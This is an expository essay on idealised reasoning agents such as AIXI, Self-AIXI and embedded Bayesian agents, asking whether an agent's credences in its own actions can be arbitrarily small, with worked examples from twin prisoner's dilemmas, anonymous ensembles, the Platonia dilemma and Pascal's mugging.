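A complete model of an ideal agent should specify how probable the agent considers each of its possible actions and what it expects to happen after each one. AIXI, the best-known model, specifies only what the agent expects to happen after each action. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) represents the environment as a program q. A universal computer U runs q on the agent's actions to produce the future percepts U(q, a1 … am). A *percept* is the observation and reward that the agent receives after an action.

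At the doors, one of AIXI's environment programs might output a garden when its input is "left" and a cellar when its input is "right". The program doesn't assign probabilities to its inputs, so, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes, AIXI's environments are not joint probability distributions over actions and percepts. AIXI therefore can't use a million past left turns to predict its next turn.

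This fails when the world contains agents like AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour in this way, so none of its hypotheses describes a world with a second AIXI in it.

### An agent that forecasts its later choices

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed a variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI, which does have act credences. It keeps one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own *policy*, the rule that gives each action a probability after each history. Its credence in an action is the average of the probabilities that the candidate policies give that action, weighted by how well each policy has predicted its behaviour so far.

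AIXI searches through all its possible future choices, whereas Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead. Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get from taking each action now and then behaving as it predicts it will, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It chose its past actions in the same way, so it can learn from them to predict its future choices. Once it predicts that it will plan one step ahead at the next step, its current choice amounts to planning two steps ahead, and the effective horizon can keep growing as its predictions improve.

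Self-predicting agents do use credences about their own actions, but mostly to forecast later choices, which even Levi allows. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

Self-AIXI treats its actions as evidence about its policy but not about its environment. If it considers going right, it revises its forecast of what it will do afterwards, but not its beliefs about what is behind the door. An agent that reasons this way would ignore relevant evidence if it might share a cause with its surroundings, as when a program plays against a copy of itself.

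### Hypotheses that include the agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace the two mixtures with one. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, written λ, which gives probabilities to the whole sequence of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent starts with a weight w(λ) for each universe, and its probability for a history h is the weighted sum

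ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) × λ(h)

After that history, its credence that it will take action a is

ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h)

where w(λ | h) is the weight that λ has after Bayes' rule has taken account of h. Taking the action, or supposing that it does, changes the weights again:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Universes in which the action was likely gain weight, and those that ruled it out drop to zero. The agent uses the new weights to predict the next percept e, and the value of the action is

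Q(h, a) = Σ ρ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × r(e) + γ × V(h, a, e)]

Here r(e) is the reward in the percept e, and V is the expected value of everything after it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

The simplest of these agents computes V from its forecast of its own behaviour, as Self-AIXI does. A more powerful version plans all its later actions but still conditions on each one. Both follow evidential decision theory. As Meulemans and colleagues put it, the agent behaves as if its action decided which universe it lives in, though it only learns from the action which universes remain possible.

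The paper requires a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that ρ gives every finite history a probability above zero, so that the agent can condition on any action. A single universe in which everything happens uniformly at random is enough to meet this requirement.

Such a universe gives the right-hand door a probability of one half on every visit, but a million left turns reduce the universe's weight by a factor of about 10^301,030. If no other universe allowed a right turn, the act credence would be even smaller than this reduced weight. The grain of uncertainty therefore ensures only that act credences are above zero, which is the weakest of the four claims about them. A simplicity prior gives a much higher bound, near 2^-K.

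### Including the true universe

Accurate predictions require a second condition, the *grain of truth*. Let ν be the true universe, which combines the agent's actual policy and environment. The condition holds if there is a constant C > 0 such that ρ(h) ≥ C × ν(h) for every history h. If the true universe is one of the hypotheses, its prior weight can serve as C.

Meulemans and colleagues adapt a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If the grain of truth holds, the total variation distance between the agent's predictions and the true probabilities goes to zero as the history grows, with probability 1 under ν. This distance is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event in the whole future. The same holds for predictions made after the agent acts but before it receives the next percept.

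If the agent's policy is deterministic, its credence in the actions it rejects therefore goes to zero. The theorem does not guarantee accurate beliefs about what those actions would have led to, because it covers only histories that the true universe produces, and a right turn that the agent never takes does not occur in any of them.

A related bound limits how long the agent can stay unsure of its own actions, because its expected total prediction loss is at most −log2 w(ν) bits. If its policy is deterministic, the probabilities it gives to actions it doesn't take therefore have a finite expected sum over time, like the probabilities a simplicity prior gives to breaking a simple routine. So the agent cannot both predict its own actions accurately and give every action a fixed minimum probability, unless it actually takes every action from time to time.

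It is hard to include the true universe among an agent's hypotheses, because the agent's policy depends on its beliefs. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and each works out its best response. The first agent's best response may be missing from the second agent's list. If the second agent adds it, its beliefs change, and its own best response may change to one that is missing from the first agent's list. An agent that predicts itself has the same problem, since adding its current policy to its hypotheses may change that policy.

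Adding policies to the lists one at a time may never end. Using all of Solomonoff's hypotheses doesn't work either, because the mixture of them can't describe an agent that plans with it. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it.

*Reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, make such a set possible. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may consult the same oracle.

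A reflective oracle can answer a program's questions about the program's own actions without contradiction, because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. Suppose a program at the doors asks the oracle whether the program is more than 50% likely to go right, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always go left, and if it always answered no, the program would always go right, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle instead answers yes half the time, so the program goes right with probability one half and neither answer is wrong.

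Bob could not be forecast accurately because he sees the forecast number and defies it. This program instead gets only a yes or a no from the oracle, which can randomise between them. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can give consistent answers about every such program at once.

A program can work out another program's probabilities to any precision by querying the oracle with one value of p after another. It can therefore average over all programs that use the oracle and choose the best response to that average. An agent that does this is also a program that uses the oracle, so its hypotheses include universes that contain it. Meulemans and colleagues prove this for their agents when the rest of the environment is also a program that can use the oracle.

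An ideal self-predicting agent need not know its own action in advance. It gives positive weight to the universe containing its actual policy, but also to many others, and has to learn from its history which one it is in. By contrast, a logically omniscient agent that knows its source code gives zero credence to every action it rejects.

One drawback of this solution is that a reflective oracle can treat programs that run forever without an output as though they had given any output at all. The paper's alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, excludes these programs but limits how often an agent can consult the oracle before each action. No computer can implement either device, and all the agents in a world must share the same one. According to the paper, practical approximations will probably not satisfy the grain of truth.

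### A twin prisoner's dilemma, round by round

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose that they play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and see each other's moves afterwards. The agent doesn't know that its opponent is a copy, and it considers three universes:

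- **Steady twins** (prior weight 0.5): both players always cooperate.
- **Wavering twins** (0.4): the players always make the same move, and they defect with probability 1/2 in each round.
- **Wavering agent** (0.1): the agent defects with probability 1/2 in each round, and its opponent always cooperates.

If the agent cooperates, its opponent does too in all three universes, so cooperating is worth 2. If the agent supposes that it defects, it rules out the steady twins, which leaves a weight of 0.8 on the wavering twins and 0.2 on the third universe. Defecting is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Since cooperating is worth more, the agent and its copy both cooperate.

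Each round of cooperation halves the weight of both wavering universes relative to the steady one:

| Rounds of cooperation so far | Weight of the steady twins | Credence in defecting | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1 in 6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 in 10 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1 in 2,050 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 1 in 2.1 million | 1.4 |
| 225 | 1 minus 2 × 10^-68 | 10^-68 | 1.4 |

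The credence in defecting falls to 10^-68, but the value of defecting stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio between the weights of the two universes in which the agent might defect, and cooperation lowers both weights at the same rate. Conditioning on a very improbable action can therefore give a stable answer. That answer may still be wrong, since even after 225 rounds it depends entirely on the original weights of 0.4 and 0.1.

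Under a simplicity prior, the credence would fall much more slowly. The universe in which both twins cooperate for 225 rounds and then defect would keep it at roughly one in 14,000, before accounting for the constant. Defecting would probably be worth less too, because a universe in which only one of two identical programs changes its behaviour takes longer to describe. If that description took ten extra bits, the odds would be about a thousand to one that both twins would defect rather than just one, and defecting would be worth about 1.002.

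Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, whichever universal computer defines the prior. This holds because two similar programs take fewer bits to describe together than separately.

A causal agent would not use this information. It would hold its opponent's move fixed, find that defecting always raises its payoff by exactly 1, and defect whatever its act credences were. Ortega's *universal ai as imitation* also uses a simplicity-weighted mixture over whole histories of actions and observations, but treats the agent's actions as interventions rather than evidence. The agent then chooses by sampling from its own forecast. With these three universes, its credence in defecting would stay at 1/4 as long as it happened to cooperate, because the opponent's cooperation is equally probable in all of them. This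 credence would be accurate, since the agent would defect with that probability.

### How small changes to the prior alter the outcome

The value in the table stays stable because both wavering universes have the same rate of defection. Suppose instead that the wavering agent defects with probability 1/10. Each round of cooperation is then stronger evidence against the wavering twins than against the wavering agent. The value of defecting rises from 1.10 at the start to 1.97 after five rounds and 2.26 after six. In the seventh round the agent defects, although it gave that action a credence of only 1.5%.

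Its copy reasons in the same way and also defects. This can happen only in the universe of the wavering twins, so the agent becomes certain that it lives there. It cooperates from then on, since it is sure that its opponent will match its move. But defection has probability one half in every round in that universe, so the agent's act credence stays at one half forever, even though it never defects again.

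The agent's self-knowledge fails because none of its three hypotheses includes its actual behaviour, which is to cooperate for six rounds, defect once and then cooperate forever. In the first version, the steady twins happened to describe the agent correctly, but changing one number in a hypothesis changed the agent's policy, and with it the true universe.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent corrects its view of an action before trying it, which is sometimes possible. The agent starts with credence α that its opponent has the same policy, and otherwise treats the opponent's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better exactly when this credence exceeds one half. Suppose that α is 0.1 and that a policy drawn from the prior has an even chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. Both agents defect at first, but each matching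 pair of moves doubles the odds that they have the same policy. After four rounds the odds are 16 to 9 in favour, and both agents cooperate from then on.

If α is too low, the agents defect forever. Matching moves are always evidence that the agents share a policy, but even an endless run of defections provides limited evidence if "always defect" has a substantial prior weight. If that policy has a weight of 0.05 and every other policy that would defect forever has zero weight, the agents eventually cooperate when α is above about 0.048.

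### When the credence reaches zero

In the first version of the game, the agent gives defecting a positive credence at any finite time. In the limit this credence is zero, which leaves the value of defecting undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it by a *conditional completion*. They take a sequence of belief states, each of which gives every history a positive probability, that converges to the limiting belief state. They then use the limit of the conditional probabilities.

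The answer depends on the sequence. Suppose the limit is certainty that both players cooperate. If mutual defection has probability ε and the agent defects alone with the much smaller probability ε², then defecting is worth 1 in the limit. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is worth 3. The agent's credence that it will defect goes to zero in both cases, but it should cooperate in the first and defect in the second.

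The paper's *subjective embedded equilibrium* allows either completion. It requires each agent's policy to be the best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs to match what actually happens. Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma qualifies if each agent's completion implies that its copy would defect if it did. This cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, because a Nash equilibrium evaluates each player's alternatives with the other player's policy held fixed.

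Agents in an infinitely repeated game approximately reach such equilibria if they see all moves, respond optimally to their beliefs, and satisfy the grain of truth and grain of uncertainty conditions. For every ε above zero, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, their beliefs about all future play are within ε of the truth.

A stricter *embedded equilibrium* uses an agreed probability distribution over possible universes to determine what untaken actions would imply. If all the agents start with the same mixture, their play approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium. The agreed distribution has to come from outside, for example from knowledge that the agents are copies.

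### Beliefs that experience does not correct

In a game with known payoffs, an agent can be wrong only about how the other players would respond. In general, it may also be wrong about the rewards, and then almost any behaviour can look optimal to it. For any computable policy, such as always going left, Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow it.

The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture and adds an environment that makes the same predictions as long as the agent follows the policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and if the agent ever deviates, this environment gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new prior has weight 1/2 on this environment and ε/2 on the ordinary mixture, where ε is a small positive number.

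While the agent goes left, the two parts of the prior make identical predictions, so their relative weights don't change. If ε is 0.01, the disastrous environment still has about 99% of the weight after a million visits. Going right is then worth at most 0.0099, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the highest possible reward behind the right-hand door. AIXI keeps going left as long as going left is worth more than 0.01 under the ordinary mixture.

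The belief in disaster survives because nothing that has happened so far counts against it, and the hypothesis of a planned change at the next visit survives for the same reason. But AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own actions, so a lower bound on those probabilities could not help it. It needs either a different prior or a reason to try the action it believes would be disastrous.

The dogmatic prior is still universal, because it gives positive weight to every environment in Solomonoff's class. In passive prediction, a bad choice of universal computer causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent that acts, however, may never collect the data that would correct its prior, so the effect can be permanent. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment.

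Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an AIXI that lives for a fixed number of steps. Each program begins with a string of bits that flips some of the agent's actions before they reach the environment, and every such string has equal weight. Every sequence of actions leads to the same predictions when averaged over the strings, so every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call the required computer unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's life. The dogmatic prior is also built for its purpose. The two results show that universality alone doesn't prevent such failures, but they don't show that a sensible prior would produce them.

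Embedded agents can fall into the same trap, and Meulemans and colleagues think they may be more prone to it. An embedded agent may believe that going right would be *evidence* that it lives in a universe with low rewards, even if the door itself does no harm. The paper proves that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs, with suitable completions, make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Such agents can predict everything that happens and still be completely wrong about the actions they reject.

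Catt and colleagues concluded that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but their argument relied on two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's policy mixture satisfies the grain of truth, which reflective oracles can secure. The second is that an unexpected action would not leave the agent's later behaviour much further from optimal than an expected one would. Meulemans and colleagues show that this second assumption fails for a Solomonoff prior on at least one universal computer. In that case, Self-AIXI doesn't converge to the best response even when its hypotheses include the true universe.

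*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also criticises the original assumptions and repairs Self-AIXI by adding exploration at a fixed rate. The resulting policy comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run if the rate is low enough. An accurate credence that the agent will take a rejected action then settles at a positive value instead of going to zero.

Such guarantees do not cover safety. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent incapacitated by exploration would still count as optimal afterwards, because all policies are equally good once it can no longer affect anything.

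## When the agent is an anonymous member of a large ensemble

So far, the reasoner at the doors has known which agent it is. Suppose instead that it is one of N reasoners in identical buildings, all with the same memories of a million left turns and the same view of two doors. They form an *anonymous ensemble*, a set of agents, none of which can infer from its evidence which member it is.

Each building also contains a sealed card. The N cards are numbered 1 to N, and every reasoner knows this. Each reasoner is about to open its card and type the number. If a reasoner has no reason to expect one number more than another, its credence that it will type any particular number is 1/N. That is 10^-10 in an ensemble of ten billion, and a large enough ensemble makes it arbitrarily small.

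The average credence across N rival actions is 1/N under any prior. A simplicity prior gives actions with short descriptions more than this average, but an agent that is an anonymous member of a large ensemble does not. It gives typing "1" the same 1/N as typing a patternless ten-digit number.

The problem remains when there are only two options. Suppose one card is marked "right", all the others are marked "left", and each reasoner will go through the door marked on its card. Both doors are unlocked, so going right is available and clearly distinct from going left. Each reasoner's credence in going right is still 1/N, or 10^-68 in an ensemble of 10^68.

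### What keeps the credence small

If a reasoner thinks it is equally likely to be any member of the ensemble, its credence in an action is the share of members who will take it. In an ensemble of two, any action that at least one member takes has a credence of at least one half. If a thousandth of the members will go right, the credence in going right is 1/1000, however large the ensemble is. If every member will go right, the credence is 1, even though the reasoner doesn't know which member it is.

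So the members' actions have to differ. Since identical reasoners with identical evidence make the same decision, the difference has to come from something outside their evidence, such as a sealed card, a die or a hardware fault.

The credence also stops being tiny as soon as a reasoner opens its card. In an ensemble of ten billion, reading the number supplies about 33 bits of evidence and raises the reasoner's credence that it will type that number from 10^-10 to nearly 1. Other evidence about which reasoner it is may not change the credence. If every building had different wallpaper, a reasoner could identify itself as the one with green stripes, but if someone had dealt the cards at random, its credence in each number would still be 1/N.

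Finally, the reasoner has to be confident that it understands the arrangement. If it gives a credence of 10^-12 to the possibility that someone printed "right" on every card, its credence in going right is at least 10^-12, and increasing N beyond a trillion hardly lowers it. A simplicity prior always gives such possibilities some probability, because "all the reasoners go right on the next visit" has a short description. So 1/N is the credence in going right *given* the arrangement, and the overall credence can be much higher.

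Ensembles of 10^68 members would also be hard to find. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, roughly estimates that 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed in the visible universe. If each star had eight planets and each planet had seven billion people, there would be about 1.7 × 10^33 people, and 1/N would be about 6 × 10^-34. But some cosmological theories describe a universe vastly larger than its visible part, so physics doesn't clearly rule out larger ensembles.

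### Whether all members deserve equal credence

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2004) is the best-known defence of equal credences. Dr. Evil is on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when a group of philosophers sends him a message that they have created a duplicate of him, with experiences exactly like his, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now have a credence of one half that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

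Elga's general principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals can't tell their situations apart. The principle doesn't require anyone to give even odds that they are a deceived brain in a vat, because that hypothesis describes a different possible world.

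To defend the principle, Elga imagines a man called Al who knows that researchers will duplicate him overnight. They will also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and doesn't affect the duplication. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%, and it should stay there if he learns that he is Al, since the toss has nothing to do with who he is. Elga argues that it should also stay at 10% if Al learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

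Being Al with heads must be one ninth as probable as being Al with tails, and one ninth as probable as being the duplicate with tails. So the two possibilities with tails are equally probable, at 45% each. Being Al with heads gets 5%, which leaves 5% for being the duplicate with heads. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 50%.

The step about the either-or information is disputed. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has exactly that information. But Al knew beforehand that someone would wake in this state of mind however the coin landed, so he learns nothing about the coin by waking up. The argument works for any two members of an ensemble, and if all N credences are equal, each is 1/N.

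Elga is uncomfortable that Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats with experiences like his own, each facing torture if it *did* surrender. The philosophers could respond with thousands of brains, and he could respond with millions. Similarly, someone could lower an agent's credence in an action as far as they liked by creating enough copies of the agent that will do something else.

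Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that mere ignorance of who one is, unlike a fair roulette wheel, gives no good reason for a particular probability. In his example, Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to bet on, and Jane then hears that Mack has won. Her credence that the die landed on 2 was one in six, but now it has to match her credence that horse 2 won, and she knows nothing about horses. Al's credence in heads may likewise become vague when he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

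Weatherson would represent such a state of mind by a set of probability functions, so that a credence can be an interval such as 0.2 to 0.8. This doesn't restore a lower bound. In each function, the N credences, one for each member of the ensemble, add up to 1, so at least one is 1/N or less. Weatherson still treats the members symmetrically, so the set also contains versions of each function with the members' roles swapped. Every member's interval therefore reaches down to 1/N or below.

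His other main objection concerns infinite ensembles. Morgan learns that she is one of infinitely many duplicates, each with a serial number in invisible ink on her left leg. If she gives every number the same credence, that credence has to be zero, although she is certain that she has some number. If she were about to type her number, her credence in that act would also be zero, so even the weakest claim about act credences, that they are above zero, would be false.

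She has a second number of the same kind on her right leg. Only finitely many numbers are smaller than the left number, whatever it is, so if she learned it first, she would be certain that the right one was larger. By the same reasoning, if she learned the right number first, she would be certain that the left one was larger. This is a serious problem for equal credences in general, but it doesn't arise for a reasoner who knows that N is a particular finite number.

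In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) denies that rationality requires any particular credences about which duplicate you are. If you wake up unsure of the time, your credences can reflect what you know about the biological process that determined when you woke, but no process assigns you to one duplicate rather than another. Adlam therefore thinks that your credences in the duplicate case only express how much you care about each duplicate.

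In one of Adlam's examples, five copies of a person are numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and spend a year in comas, fed in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, they must bet on their own number before learning their weight. To maximise their total winnings, all should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they value winnings in proportion to the winner's weight, all should bet on 10, provided the heaviest copy weighs more than twice as much as each of the lightest. Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* gives a similar case in which copies bet on their hair colour and may reasonably ignore one who is about to die.

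If this is right, a credence of 1/N is allowed but not required, and so is almost any other value. This doesn't help the thesis, because a single permissible counterexample refutes it.

The counterexample also works without duplicates. The reasoner with green-striped wallpaper knows which member it is, but if someone deals the cards at random, 1/N is the chance that it received a given card. An agent can therefore have a tiny credence in its own next action without being anonymous, for example when it will obey the result of a fair lottery.

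### Favouring members that are easy to describe

A simplicity prior spreads credence over the members differently, giving more to those that are easier to pick out. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) combines Solomonoff's distribution with the idea that one should think of one's present experience as selected from all experiences. According to *Summary of UDASSA*, the weights apply to "observer moments", single moments of an observer's consciousness.

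Hutter also counts these bits to compare theories of the universe. He adds the length of the description of an observer's location to the length of the theory, and prefers the theory with the smallest total. If he left out the location, the best theory would be a very short program that prints every possible pattern, which has the same drawback as Arbital's library of every possible book.

Hutter counts 33 bits to pick out one person among seven billion. Picking out a member of an ensemble of ten billion also takes about 33 bits if every member has an index of the same length. Each member then has a weight of 10^-10, the same as under equal credences. But under a simplicity prior, some members can have descriptions shorter than their index. If "the one with card 1" takes only 5 bits, that member gets a credence of about 1/32, roughly 300 million times that of a typical member.

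This restores the lower bound for typing "1" and for the single card that says "right". The phrase "the reasoner whose card says 'right'" doesn't get longer as the ensemble grows. If that phrase takes 40 bits to express as a program, the credence in going right stays at about 10^-12 or higher for any N. Every member of an infinite ensemble can also have a positive credence, which avoids Morgan's problem. For most members, the counting limit still keeps the lower bound tiny.

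The drawback is that all the members have the same evidence and therefore the same credences. Each of the ten billion believes it has a 1 in 32 chance of holding card 1. Suppose each can take a bet that wins 50 if it holds that card and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet seems to be worth about 0.6, so all of them accept. One member wins 50 and the others lose 1 each. Adlam's view allows this if they care about the holder of card 1 enough to outweigh the others' losses, but that would be an odd preference.

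It is also unclear which members are easy to describe. In the discussion of the post *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, one commenter names two candidates, the copy numbered 0 and the copy nearest the centre, which may be different individuals. Another imagines making 10^100 copies of a person and telling each its own 100-digit number. Making the copies adds 100 digits to the description of any one of them, and telling them their numbers adds no more.

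The post argues that a simplicity prior leads agents into losing trades. A coin decides whether an agent is copied, so the agent gives a credence of 1/2 to not being copied and 1/4 to being each of the two copies. One copy then dies. The post assumes that picking out the survivor no longer takes an extra bit, so the odds return to even. The agent will then agree to give up 2 chocolate bars if it was not copied in return for 2.1 if it was. Combined with its earlier trades, this leaves the copies worse off and nobody better off.

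A commenter replies that Solomonoff's hypotheses describe an agent's whole history, so surviving is ordinary evidence. Surviving moves the credences to 2/3 for not being copied and 1/3 for being the surviving copy, and the agent refuses the last trade. The reply seems correct, so the trades don't refute the simplicity prior. But if a reasoner knows that someone dealt the cards fairly, favouring card 1 because it is easy to describe still looks like a mistake.

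### A tiny probability that agents would choose

The reasoners with cards simply find themselves with tiny act credences, but ideal reasoners in the Platonia dilemma would choose to have them. The dilemma comes from a 1983 magazine column that Hofstadter (1985) reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*. An oil trillionaire called Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. If exactly one replies by telegram within 48 hours, that person wins a billion dollars; otherwise nobody wins anything. They may not contact one another or share the prize, and a telegram costs them nothing.

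Hofstadter assumes that the players are *superrational*, meaning that each expects the others to reason as it does and takes this into account. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, and he thinks ideal reasoners in the same situation will also reach the same answer. Nobody can then win, because either all twenty players send a telegram or none do.

The players can do better by each sending with some probability p. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is

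S(p) = N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

There are N possible senders, each sends with probability p, and the other N − 1 all have to refrain. To find the best p, one takes the rate at which S changes with p:

N × (1 − p)^(N − 2) × (1 − N × p)

The chance of success rises with p until p reaches 1/N and then falls, so the best probability is 1/N. The chance of success is then (1 − 1/N)^(N − 1). For twenty players it is 0.95^19, or 0.377, so each player has just under a 2% chance of winning the billion. As N grows, the chance of success approaches 1/e, about 0.368.

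With a billion players, the best probability of sending is 10^-9, and a player who adopts that policy and knows it has an act credence of 10^-9 in sending. With 10^68 players, both the probability and the credence would be 10^-68.

A fixed minimum would ruin the plan. If each of a billion players independently sends with a probability of at least 10^-6, an average of at least 1,000 telegrams will arrive. When N is large, the chance of getting exactly one telegram depends almost entirely on the average number:

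| Average number of telegrams | Chance that exactly one arrives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.045% |
| 1,000 | about 5 × 10^-432 |

A minimum probability of 10^-6 does no harm with a million players or fewer, but any fixed minimum becomes disastrous if the ensemble is large enough. Exploration has the same effect. If a billion players each explored one time in a thousand, about a million telegrams would arrive.

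If the minimum applied only to beliefs, the players could still send with a probability of 10^-9, but each would overestimate that probability by a factor of a thousand. Each would therefore expect about 1,000 telegrams and wrongly consider the best available plan hopeless.

The argument depends on how the players make decisions. Causal decision theorists treat the other players' choices as fixed. Sending then cannot hurt them and wins the prize if nobody else sends, so twenty such players all send and get nothing. If the other nineteen followed the plan, a player who was certain to send would win with probability 0.377 instead of 0.019. Real people often feel this temptation. When Hofstadter asked twenty friends to play a one-round prisoner's dilemma against one another, only six cooperated.

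### Whether the action is rolling the die

A defender of the thesis could say that the player's action is rolling a die and acting on the result. The player's credence in doing that is close to 1, and 10^-9 is only the probability of a particular result. Likewise, each reasoner with a card is nearly certain that it will open the card and follow it.

Hofstadter takes a similar view when he answers the common objection that a player whose roll comes up bad can't win by obeying the die, and so might as well send a telegram anyway. He replies that someone who would do so never really decided to obey the die. For players who don't trust themselves, he imagines a button marked "R" that rolls a die and then irrevocably sends the player's name or doesn't.

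If the die is separate from the player, the defender is right about the *next* action, which is to roll. By the time the player has to send or refrain, the result has made one of these nearly certain. The defence is weaker when the randomness is part of how the agent chooses, because sending is then its next action and its credence in sending is 1/N. One can still say that the agent chose the lottery, but this turns the thesis into a claim about choices rather than actions.

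Even with the "R" button, the players need to give a tiny probability to a simple action they could take without a lottery. Suppose another button sends the telegram directly. If each of a billion players had an independent 10^-6 chance of pressing it, about 1,000 telegrams would arrive regardless of the dice. The plan works well only if each player's chance of pressing it is about 10^-9 or less.

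Wolf's dilemma, another problem from Hofstadter, has no lottery. Each of twenty people can push a button to get $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Ideal reasoners who expect one another to think alike should all refrain.

Suppose each person nevertheless has an independent probability q of pushing. Refraining is then worth $1,000 × (1 − q)^(N − 1) on average. This exceeds $100 only if (1 − q)^(N − 1) is above 0.1, so q has to be below about 11% for twenty people and below 2.3 × 10^-9 for a billion. If q can't be lower than 10^-6, refraining in a group of a billion is practically worthless, so everyone would push and get $100 instead of $1,000. Hofstadter calls this kind of collapse "reverberant doubt", since anyone who notices a slight hesitation in themselves has to expect the same hesitation in everyone else.

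### Shared and independent chances

The plan for the Platonia dilemma also requires the players' dice to be independent, which matters most when the players are exact copies. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes two games in which an agent and its copy each choose heads or tails. In the first game they win by making the same choice, which they always do. In the second they win by making different choices, and reasoning can't help them because whatever leads one to choose heads leads the other to choose heads too. They win the second game half the time if they flip independent coins, but always lose if they use random number generators that are also exact copies. A commenter points out that if each player can see whether it is player 1 or player 2, player 1 can choose one side and player 2 the other.

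In the Platonia dilemma, identical dice would make all the players send or none of them, so nobody would ever win. With independent dice, exactly one player would send about 37% of the time. If the players instead had sealed cards with different numbers, the rule "send if your card is numbered 1" would produce exactly one telegram every time. Under all three arrangements, each player has a credence of 1/N in sending before looking at the die or card, but the chance that someone wins ranges from 0 to 1.

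The same distinction applies to a lower bound. Suppose each of the billion players has a credence of 10^-6 that a flaw in their common reasoning will make them *all* send, and otherwise expects the dice to decide. Each player's act credence in sending is slightly above 10^-6, and the average number of telegrams is again about 1,000. But the chance of exactly one telegram is still about 0.368, because the extra telegrams would all arrive together in the one case in a million where the flaw exists.

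A simplicity prior leaves mostly this shared kind of doubt, because "every player sends" has a shorter description than most lists of which players send. The Platonia dilemma therefore rules out a fixed rate of independent exploration in very large ensembles, but players can keep the lower bound that a simplicity prior gives and still follow the best plan.

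## The penalty on supposing oneself uniquely influential

A vast number of other people can make a probability tiny even for a reasoner that knows exactly which agent it is. Suppose a stranger asks it for five dollars and promises to save N lives in return. If it pays, one can describe its action as "I hand over five dollars" or as "I hand over five dollars and thereby save N lives". The movement of the hand is the same, but the longer description is true only if the shorter one is, so it can't be more probable:

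P(pay and thereby save N) = P(pay) × P(paying saves N | pay)

If the reasoner has a credence of 1/20 that it will pay, and a credence of one over a googolplex that paying would save the lives, its credence that it will pay and thereby save them is one over twenty googolplexes. Its credence that it will pay is still 1/20. A factor as small as one over a googolplex is harder to justify, because a promise to save a googolplex lives is short, so a simplicity prior doesn't make it that improbable.

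### How the stakes outgrow the prior

In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger claims to have powers from outside the simulation we supposedly live in, and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky's later *Pascal's Muggle* replaces the threat with an offer and starts with smaller numbers. If the stranger promises to save a googol lives, a simplicity prior may be enough to dismiss him. A program that specifies his world, its physics and his motives could easily take more than 332 bits. His story would then have a prior below 10^-100, and paying him would save less than one life on average.

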